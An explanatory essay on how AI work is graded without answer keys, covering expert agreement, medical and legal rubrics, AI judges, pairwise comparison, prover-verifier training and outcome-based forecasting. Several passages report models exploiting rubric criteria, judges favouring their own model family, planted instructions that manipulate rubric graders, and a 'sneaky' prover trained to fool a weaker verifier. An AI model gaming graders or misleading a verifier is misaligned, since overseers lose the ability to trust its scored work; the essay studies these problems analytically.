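The testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs the 220 public tasks itself and uses a panel of judges to compare models with one another. In November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* placed Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top, within ten rating points of one another, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. The benchmark page does not give the panel's rate of agreement with human professionals, so its rankings do not update the 71% figure.

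### What 71% agreement implies

Suppose that each case has a right answer, that there are only two possible verdicts, and that each expert gives the right one with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.71 gives *q* = 0.82, so each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%. The equation also has the solution *q* = 0.18, which the agreement rate alone cannot rule out, because experts who are usually wrong agree just as often as experts who are usually right.

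Experts who are right 82% of the time are good enough to train a model if their errors are random. In the previous section's terms, they pass 18% of wrong attempts and fail 18% of correct ones, so the signal is 0.64 times as strong as a perfect grader's. On a task that the model solves half the time, training needs about 2.4 times as many attempts as it would with a perfect grader. When verdicts split evenly between pass and fail, this multiple is 1 ÷ kappa.

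Under the same assumptions, having a panel grade every training attempt wastes expert time. A majority vote of five experts would reduce the multiple from 2.4 to about 1.2, but each attempt would need five verdicts. The developer would therefore need about six verdicts for every one from a perfect grader, compared with 2.4 from single experts. Generating an attempt usually costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, so it is better to have single experts grade more attempts. Panels make more sense for a test set, where the developer reuses each answer many times.

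All of this depends on the errors being independent and the cases being equally hard. The same 71% agreement can arise in other ways:

| Source of the disagreement | One expert is right | Majority of five is right | Very large panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all cases equally hard | 82% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| All experts make the same mistake on 10% of cases, with independent errors on the rest | 72% | 85% | 90% |
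| 42% of cases are obvious, and experts in effect toss a coin on the rest | 71% | 71% | 71% |

With three graders per case, as in GDPval, these situations would be indistinguishable because, leaving ties aside, all three graders would agree on about 56% of cases in each. With five graders, the coin tosses would be easier to detect because they would raise the share of cases that split three to two from 21% to 36%. Shared mistakes would raise it only to 23%, so finding them requires ground truth from outside the panel.

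### Shared mistakes and different standards

Peer review provides some evidence that experts' errors are not independent. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the scores from NeurIPS 2014, which they had chaired. They divided each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

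Once they had removed the differences in leniency, the shared and personal parts accounted for about half the variation each.

If reviewers' personal opinions were independent, averaging would cancel much of them out, and the average scores of two separate committees of three should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, and it was 0.59 in 2021, when committees usually had four reviewers. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. Huang points out that a statistical model can wrongly count the resulting agreement as a sign of the paper's quality.

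Discussion seems to increase agreement among reviewers more than it increases their reliability. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement between reviewers fell by roughly a tenth after authors replied to the reviews. But at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the discussion period. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A developer who asks graders to confer until they agree may therefore get labels that are more confident but no more accurate.

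Experts can also disagree because they want different things. One law firm may want a memo to mention every risk, while another wants only the risks that could change the client's decision. Adding lawyers to the panel would not show which memo is right, and the majority would depend on which lawyers the developer invited. As with the indemnity clause, graders can settle part of the dispute once they know which standard applies, but somebody has to choose that standard first.

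Better training can reduce disagreement between experts, but the effect may not last. The US immigration courts responded to disparities between judges with more training, mentoring and supervision. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, the disparities had narrowed somewhat by 2009 but had widened markedly by 2016. In the meantime, the backlog of cases had grown and the government was pressing for faster decisions.

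Even knowing what happened later does not settle some disputes. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish breast pathologists reviewed ten biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. In every case, doctors had since removed more tissue and found it benign, and the next annual mammogram was normal. These results don't show whether the cells in the original biopsy were atypical, because atypia is a sign of higher cancer risk, and many people at higher risk never develop cancer.

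### Whether experts set a ceiling

People often argue that expert grading can bring an AI model up to the level of its graders but no further. If the graders cannot tell excellent work from work that is merely good, training does not reward the model more for excellent work.

The argument treats the ability to do the work and the ability to judge it as the same thing. Many people can recognise a clearer memo or a better film edit than they could produce themselves. The professionals in GDPval compared models' work with that of another experienced professional, and by 2026 they rated the best model's work at least as good in roughly 74% of comparisons. The limits of their own skill evidently didn't prevent them from preferring something better. They could still have missed errors that would appear only when someone used the work.

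A more general reply is to pool verdicts from many experts. If an expert is right 82% of the time and the mistakes are random, the next expert will make different ones. A model trained on many experts' verdicts gets a consistent signal from what most of them get right, while their individual mistakes conflict. It can therefore approach the accuracy of a large panel even though it sees only individual verdicts. Its accuracy is then limited by the experts' collective judgment, which may be much better than any one expert's.

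A model can improve on a single expert by being more consistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe research by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who fitted simple formulas to clinicians' judgments about psychiatric patients. The formulas were usually more accurate at diagnosis than the clinicians they imitated, because they kept the general pattern of a clinician's reasoning and left out the day-to-day variation.

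Pooling verdicts can also reveal that a system is better than the people grading it. If graders are right 82% of the time, a model whose work is better on every task will win only about 82% of comparisons, and one that is better on 60% of tasks will win about 56%. Grading errors make the model's lead look smaller than it is, but with enough tasks the better system will still win more comparisons than it loses.

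But pooling works only if most experts lean towards the right answer and their errors are largely independent. If they share a mistake, a larger panel is more likely to settle on it. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but not correct.

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference seven years later. Among rejected papers, those that reviewers had scored higher attracted more citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations were not significantly correlated (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Citations are a crude measure of a paper's value, and a correlation is harder to detect among papers that have already been selected. Still, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying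 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A model trained on such scores would probably learn to avoid writing weak papers but might not learn to write important ones.

The same problem can arise when a consensus serves as the answer key. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* tested whether software could classify 240 breast biopsies. Three experienced pathologists had read every slide independently, then met several times to agree on a diagnosis for each biopsy. Software that matched all 240 diagnoses would be more consistent than most pathologists, but it would also get a perfect score while repeating any mistake the three had agreed on.

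Disagreement can be useful when the consensus is wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that if most reviewers undervalue a certain kind of paper, variation between them may keep the conference from always rejecting it. An unconventional paper can happen to get sympathetic reviewers, but a model trained on the pooled scores would mark it down every time it was submitted.

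## What can stand in for an answer key

Where no answer key exists, developers still need a way to score millions of attempts. One increasingly common substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model acting as an AI judge uses to score another model's work. Developers can also ask experts which of two answers is better, or have one model look for another's mistakes so that a weaker judge doesn't have to find them.

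### Training on a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Many of the questions had no short answer that a program could check. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Training then worked much as it did at DeepSeek, except that an AI judge scored the small model's answers against the rubric.

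In the simplest version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- warns that the combination can cause bleeding (weight 5)
- suggests a safer painkiller (weight 3)
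- uses plain language (weight 1)

An answer in plain language scores 6/9 if it gives the warning but suggests no alternative, and 4/9 if it suggests an alternative but leaves out the warning. A grader that required all three would fail both answers, but the rubric lets training favor the one with the warning.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a looser method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored higher than models trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These are relative gains over a weak baseline. Training with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric worked almost as well.

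A further experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| What the AI judge had to go on during training | Model's score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
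| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Compared with an unaided judge, the best rubric raised the score by 12 points, and the reference answer alone raised it by nearly 8. So a good part of the benefit came from giving the judge an expert's answer in some form. The weights seem to have mattered little, since removing the labels raised the score slightly in another test. A generic rubric used for every question worked worse because it left out what was particular to each case.

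The same model, GPT-4o mini, graded the HealthBench answers during both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning which answers that model tends to score highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has become the main medical rubric set. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, about ten per conversation. The Decoder reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The criteria assess accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and how well the answer follows instructions.

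OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked its verdicts against those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the judge. Macro F1 gives equal weight to criteria an answer meets and criteria it misses, and a perfect judge would score 1. Two physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as for a physician and the judge.

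Physicians disagree even on narrow questions. They gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them marked, most of which had two graders. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36, about the same as for the NeurIPS committees. Physicians might agree even less about an answer's overall quality, but splitting the judgment into small checks clearly hasn't brought them to a consensus.

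Very little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, as the indemnity clause example would suggest, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was unexplained. Physicians split most often on whether an answer should have asked for more context (30.0%), and often on emergency referrals (25.8%), where mistakes can be especially dangerous.

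*ClinConsensus* (2026) repeated this kind of check with other physicians on a Chinese benchmark. It compared two groups, one mostly of junior doctors and the other mostly of more senior ones, on 82,500 matching decisions and found substantial but uneven agreement.

Early models improved quickly on HealthBench. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the later reasoning model o3. On a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%. But an average can hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that scores fell by a third when the benchmark counted a model's worst performance instead of its average.

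More recent scores are hard to compare with these because some now include a correction for length. In June 2026, a preview of GPT-5.6 topped LLMReference's *HealthBench* ranking, which covered only three models, with a score of 57.0 with the correction and 55.6 without it. The uncorrected score is lower than o3's, but that could reflect shorter answers or a different test set-up rather than weaker medical ability. The set-up can affect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company revised that model's HealthBench scores in September after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

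A newer version, HealthBench Professional, focuses on clinicians' own tasks. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) asked physicians in the relevant specialty to answer every task, with web access and no time limit. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of GPT-5.4 for medical professionals, scored 59.0, higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 alone (48.1). By May 2026 another system, MDIA, had reached 62.7, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026).

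AI judges produce those scores, but physicians who read the answers reached a similar verdict. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses by models and by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the other physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. It also found that the model missed warning signs less often and was less likely to leave out questions it needed to ask.

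Medical advice requires a lot of judgment, and its graders disagree a lot, yet models have overtaken physicians on these tests within a few years. That counts against the view that AI can learn quickly only where a program can check the answer. It doesn't show how much rubrics contributed, since models also gained from better general training. OpenAI has had physicians review more than 700,000 model responses and turns their feedback into rubrics, but it describes the rubrics mainly as a way to measure progress.

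### Rubrics that models write for themselves

Physicians' time is expensive, and only someone who can already do the work can write a reference answer. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model without physicians or reference answers. The model in training writes several answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one improved answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. A separate AI judge checks each of the original answers against these criteria.

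For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might be that an answer acknowledges the symptoms, suggests changes to diet and exercise, recommends seeing a doctor, avoids a definite diagnosis and has a sympathetic tone. An answer that meets the other four criteria but gives a definite diagnosis scores 4/5.

A model can learn from criteria that contain only its own knowledge because its answers differ where it is unsure. One answer may mention a drug interaction that the others omit, another may recommend the right test, and the combined answer can include both. In the experiments, the combined answer differed from the majority of the answers on 5% to 15% of questions, and it was sometimes correct when it matched none of them.

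Jayalath and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on 500 HealthBench conversations held out from training. Physicians wrote the test's rubrics, so the models could not succeed just by meeting their own criteria. The models improved, and a single answer from a trained model was as good as or better than a combined answer from the original one, with about a ninth of the computation. But the gains stopped once a model's answers became similar, because there was little left to combine. And if every answer contains the same mistake, the rubric will probably contain it too.

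Chen and colleagues survey many other ways to generate criteria automatically. A model can compare good answers with bad ones and describe the difference, or collect mistakes from earlier attempts. Some researchers extract criteria from court judgments or from scientific review articles, where experts have already set out what matters.

Rubrics vary widely in quality. On RubricBench, a test in the survey with 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, AI judges were 27% more accurate on average with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The models tended to write criteria about visible features such as format and length, and often left out unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible. Giving the models more computing time did not close the gap. On another test, JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and fell to 42.9% when it used rubrics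 that a model had written without special care.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. The results probably differ because Gunjal and colleagues' models wrote from good reference answers, and because RubricBench deliberately selects difficult cases. Models seem more reliable at breaking an expert's answer into checks than at working out for themselves what an expert would care about.

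### Missing criteria and saturated rubrics

A rubric can give considerable credit to dangerous advice. One question from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him. The rubric awards points for the safe dose, but also for the formula, the patient's data and the interpretation of his results. An answer that recommended all 780 units at once could still earn 9 of the 22 available points, even after losing one for ignoring the risk of overcorrection.

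Developers can reduce this problem by using criteria that act as a veto, or by giving credit for one step only if an earlier one is correct. But somebody has to anticipate the mistake. In the ibuprofen example, an answer that also told the patient to stop taking the blood thinner would still score 6/9, because no criterion covers that advice.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) looks for such gaps on HealthBench. A model inserts errors into medical answers written by o3, and an AI judge grades each answer with and without the errors. If an error doesn't change the verdict on any criterion, the two versions almost always tie, however serious the error. Judges from three model families did not always agree on which version should win.

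Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any finite list of criteria, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the resulting score. This rules out a universal rubric, but we can't infer much from it about how badly a particular rubric fails in medicine or law, where the standard isn't arbitrary. The proof is a better argument for writing new criteria for each question.

Rubrics also become less informative as models improve. Yes-or-no criteria can distinguish poor answers from acceptable ones, but many good and excellent answers meet every criterion. Once all the answers to a question get the same score, the model stops learning from that question. Some developers therefore update the rubric during training. One method, OnlineRubrics, compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model and writes criteria based on the differences. Another, DR Tulu, adds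 negative criteria when the model starts to exploit the existing ones. These methods can keep scores from bunching together, but whether higher scores reflect better work depends on the model that writes the new criteria.

### Biased judges

Even a good rubric can produce bad scores if the judge applies it badly. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes judges whose verdicts shifted with the order of the criteria, the labels on the scoring scale and small changes in wording. Judges also favored answers from their own model family, even on objective criteria, and in some tests they marked up to half of those answers' failures as successes. Epoch AI has seen a similar preference in research work. A developer who trains a model with a judge from the same family could therefore reinforce habits the two models share.

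Length is a persistent problem because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and OpenAI corrects for it on HealthBench. A confident tone may be harder to correct for, since experts sometimes have good reason to be confident. The physicians who work with OpenAI flag responses that sound too confident, and developers can base a criterion on those flags. But a judge can apply that criterion properly only if it can determine how much confidence the evidence supports.

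Some answers contain planted instructions meant to manipulate the judge. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time. Attackers can also target the rubric. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which small, natural-looking changes to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy in one subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A model trained on that judge's verdicts can remain biased even after developers correct the rubric.

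### Asking experts which answer is better

Experts can often tell which of two memos is better without being able to list the reasons in advance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparison against rubrics, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal work. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favor. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three levels, following instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as analytical depth and precision. The lawyers assessed the versions with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

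| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Typical time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pooling turned a modest difference between individual verdicts into a large difference in the rankings. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison has a 67% chance of favoring the higher level and the errors are independent, a majority of the 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. The rubric scores were so close to chance that pooling could do little to improve them. On about three-quarters of the criteria, the better and worse versions received the same mark.

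The pairwise result is weaker than it looks, though, because the higher-level work was also longer. Yang and colleagues had the lower-level work rewritten to be longer than the higher-level work, and lawyers made another 300 comparisons. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing the effect of length would leave only about 56% of verdicts favoring the higher level, close to the rubric's 54%. Some of the preference for length may be justified, since a lawyer needs space to deal with exceptions and risks. Length may also have affected the rubric scores.

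*SoK* also objects that the instructions to Claude changed every quality at once, so the "excellent" version was meant to be better all round. Real memos more often differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric is designed to detect. On US law exams, an AI judge that saw the rubric and compared answers with each other did no better than one that scored each answer against the rubric. AI judges that compare pairs can also favor the longer answer or the one in a particular position. So *JudgmentBench* is good evidence that an expert-written rubric can fail, but weaker evidence that pairwise comparison would usually do better.

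Both methods take a lot of expensive time. The lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,070 assessments. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, or roughly $16 per assessment. At that price, grading the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's training run would cost about $84 million. Large AI companies could afford that for a few valuable skills, but not for every kind of professional work. Long documents would also cost far more per assessment.

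In practice, developers collect far fewer comparisons and train a reward model to predict the rest. This brings back the problem Gao and colleagues measured, in which too much training against a learned grader makes the work worse. With a rubric, experts write the criteria once for each question, and an AI judge can apply them to any number of answers. Experts can also inspect individual criteria when something goes wrong, whereas a comparison doesn't show why an answer won.

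### Letting another model find the mistakes

A judge may be able to confirm a mistake it would never have found. For example, a junior lawyer could easily miss that a 40-page memo relies on a case overturned by a higher court, but could confirm the error in minutes once somebody points to the page. A critic is a model that looks for such mistakes. In debate, two models argue for different answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one.

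Recent training methods use parts of this idea. In RLAC, a 2025 method that Chen and colleagues describe, one model produces the work and a critic learns to pick out the claims most likely to be wrong. An external checker then examines only those claims rather than all of them. DeepSeekMath-V2 trains on mathematical proofs and evaluates whether the critic's objections are justified, so that the critic cannot do well by inventing faults. Both methods still need a way to settle the disputed point. That is feasible for a factual claim or a step in a proof, but if a critic warns that Brazil's currency may collapse, the judge cannot look up whether the warning is right.

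OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) trained models to make their work easier to check. The researchers first trained a model on school mathematics problems purely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes assessing them as they did assessing solutions from a less heavily trained model.

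The researchers then had a strong model, the prover, write solutions for a much weaker one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. They trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so each trick soon stopped working and the prover had to find another. They stopped when the prover could no longer fool the verifier.

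The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy for people to assess as before, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. So keeping solutions legible limited the gain in accuracy, at least with this method. The finding connects the training and trust routes, because a developer who trains only on results may get a more capable model whose work is harder to check. That would help with training but make trust harder to establish.

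The experiment used one set of simple problems, and it needed an answer key to tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. Its method therefore cannot by itself replace an answer key in work that depends on judgment. A verifier that learned to spot misleading arguments in mathematics might be useful in other fields, but the experiment did not test that.

### Criteria and real results

A rubric breaks one large judgment, such as whether a memo gives good advice, into many small checks, such as whether it mentions the filing deadline. This makes expert knowledge easy to apply repeatedly, but it adds no information about whether the advice worked. If physicians believe that a certain kind of reassurance helps patients, they will put it in the rubric, and a model will learn to provide that reassurance whether or not it helps.

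Some researchers have compared criteria with real results. In one commercial study described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, criteria related to users' trust predicted how many became customers, but criteria for technical ability did not. Experts might well have given the technical criteria more weight. Including criteria that predict nothing makes the total score less informative.

Results can also inform the criteria. CLR-voyance, a medical project, derives its rubrics from what happened to real patients rather than from doctors' prior beliefs. This works because hospitals treat many similar patients and record how they fare, whereas a manufacturer enters new markets too rarely to learn much about which criteria predict success.

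## Results that come late or never, and the case of business strategy

Real results could correct the mistakes that experts and rubrics share, but strategists get few results they can learn from. Most arrive years late, luck affects all of them, and none shows what would have happened under a different choice.

### The arithmetic of delay, luck and missing comparisons

If a decision takes five years to show its result, a decision-maker gets about eight rounds of learning in a 40-year career. Making more decisions at once gives them more to learn from in each round but doesn't add rounds. DeepSeek's training run took about 650 rounds, which would take about 3,250 years at five years each.

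Luck determines how many results it takes to tell good advice from bad. Say that one adviser's recommendations succeed 55% of the time and another's 50%. The standard formula for the number of cases needed from each adviser is:

cases per adviser = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly finding a difference between equally good advisers to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 50% and 55%, the formula gives about 1,560 cases per adviser. If the better adviser succeeded 60% of the time, about 385 would be enough, and at 70%, about 90. A company that makes ten major decisions a year would need 156 years to reach 1,560. After ten decisions each, the 55% adviser would have more successes than the 50% adviser about half the time, and fewer about a third of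 the time.

Training doesn't require this standard of proof, but luck slows it much as a careless grader does. If good decisions succeed 55% of the time and bad ones 50%, grading by success separates them by 5 percentage points, while a perfect grader would separate them by 100. The signal is a twentieth as strong, so training needs about 400 times as many attempts when half of them are good. For experts who agree 71% of the time and make random errors, the multiple was only 2.4. But luck, such as a currency crash, doesn't depend on how confident a memo sounds, as an expert's grade can, so its effects average out over enough cases.

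However, more cases don't show what would have happened if a different choice had been made. Suppose a client settles a lawsuit for $400,000. A trial would have cost $150,000 in fees and might have won $1 million. If the chance of winning was 70%, the trial was worth $550,000 on average and the client settled for too little. If the chance was 50%, the trial was worth $350,000 and the settlement was a good one. The client's records show $400,000 either way. Lawsuits that went to trial are a useful comparison only if they were similar to the one that settled. If lawyers tend to settle their weak cases, the win rate at trial will make those settlements look worse than they were.

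### Human strategists have the same handicap

Daniel Kahneman, a co-author of *Noise*, spent much of his career studying errors in expert intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with "feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal".

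An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, the best possible move can lose, but the odds are stable and the next hand comes within minutes. Kahneman and Klein considered firefighting and medicine fairly regular, and long-term political events and individual share prices close to unpredictable. Large business decisions seem to offer little regularity and little chance to learn from feedback. *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes on corporate decisions, asks how many mergers with clear feedback a manager is likely to see in a career.

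The best-known evidence on such experts comes from politics. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group who did forecast well, whom he called superforecasters. He could find them because they had made many forecasts that somebody scored, a record that chief executives rarely have.

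An AI strategist may therefore have a low standard to meet, because it only has to match people who have had perhaps eight rounds of noisy feedback. This weakens the argument that AI will be slow to automate strategy because it can't learn from results, since human strategists can't learn much from them either.

Tetlock's findings may not fully apply to business strategy. He tested predictions about public events, whereas managers know things about their staff and customers that no outsider could look up, and they also have to get other people to carry out the plan. An AI that matched human strategists would also have trouble proving it, because luck makes it hard to judge skill from a strategist's record. So late results may be a smaller obstacle to building such a system than to winning clients' trust in it.

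### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a late result, as when cancer researchers measure the size of a tumor instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several proxies into one prediction. The method has three steps:

1. Take past cases in which both the early measurements and the final result are known, and fit a formula that predicts the result from the measurements.
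2. Take the same early measurements for people in a new program and for a comparison group, and apply the formula to both.
3. Subtract one group's average prediction from the other's to estimate the program's long-term effect.

One test of this approach used a California job-training program that already had nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over the nine years. The estimate also had a standard error 35% smaller than one based on the full results, which would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants to be as precise. A good proxy can therefore reduce the effect of chance as well as the delay, because it leaves out many later events unrelated to the program. Estimating the effect still required a comparison group to show what would have happened without the program.

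Athey and colleagues explain that the method works only if, once the proxies are known, the final result does not depend any further on whether someone was in the program. This condition is strict because it requires the program's whole long-term effect to come through the proxies measured early.

Predicting later profit from early spending can fail when a retailer offers a discount. Suppose past customers brought in $40 of profit over five years for every $10 they spent in their first quarter. If a discount raises first-quarter spending by $20 per customer, that ratio predicts an extra $80 of profit from each. But if customers are only buying sooner what they would have bought anyway, the discount adds no profit. The ratio came from customers who came without a discount, and it may not hold for those who get one.

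Training a model on the index would make this more likely. The formula describes decisions by managers who weren't trying to raise the index, but training a model to raise it would favor discounts that do so without raising profit. Gao and colleagues saw learned graders fail in the same way. Retailers can catch the problem by checking the formula against late results as they come in, but this takes five years.

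### Training on questions that history has settled

Developers can also avoid the wait by asking a model to forecast an event that has already happened. They hide everything written afterwards and score the forecast at once.

Most of these projects use the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Saying 50% would score 0.25, and saying 100% would score 0.30. Stating the true probability gives the best average score, so a model can't gain by overstating its confidence. The grader in the earlier example had the opposite effect because it preferred confident legal memos.

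In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two 14-billion-parameter models wrote pairs of forecasts with their reasoning. The researchers ranked the two forecasts in each pair by how close they came to what happened, then trained the models on the rankings. Accuracy rose by 7% to 10% over both the original models and copies trained on randomly assigned outcomes. The second comparison is important because some models have improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random.

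*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used real outcomes as the reward in reinforcement learning. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes work of this kind in which a 14-billion-parameter model trained on more than 110,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model became substantially more accurate, but it used information the researchers had collected in advance and did not learn to search for its own.

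Later projects got strong results from small models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events occurred. The trained model beat a model from the same family seven times its size. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a small model search the web during training, with filters to remove anything published after a question's cutoff date. After training on about 2,100 questions, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. The test had only 265 questions, so the result is best read as a tie, and Opus 4.5 was nearly a year old by then.

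Replay can leak information from the future, which is hard to remove completely. A model may have read about the event in its original training, or a web page may have been updated since. In spring 2026, *FutureEval*, from the forecasting tournament website Metaculus, cautioned that outside claims of AI matching the best humans all rested on questions that had already been settled. *FutureWorld* avoids the problem by training on new questions every day as their answers arrive. But the developer then has to wait again, which is practical for next week's election and much less so for a five-year investment.

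Forecasts are also easier to grade than strategy recommendations. An election's outcome rarely depends on the forecast, so one result can grade any number of forecasts, even contradictory ones. A replayed business decision has a result only for the option the company chose. If a manufacturer entered Brazil in 2015 and an AI recommends staying out, there is no record of how staying out would have gone. Replay removes the delay, and a large supply of questions reduces the effect of luck, but neither provides results for the options the company rejected.

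### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Until recently, forecasting was an example of judgment that AI couldn't match. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events that can't be forecast from past frequencies alone.

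Harford reports that by October the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. Language models with no special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50, and one who knew the future would score 100, so even the best forecasters' scores are closer to guessing than to perfection.

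The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, though, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with predictions from 2024 instead of competing with superforecasters today.

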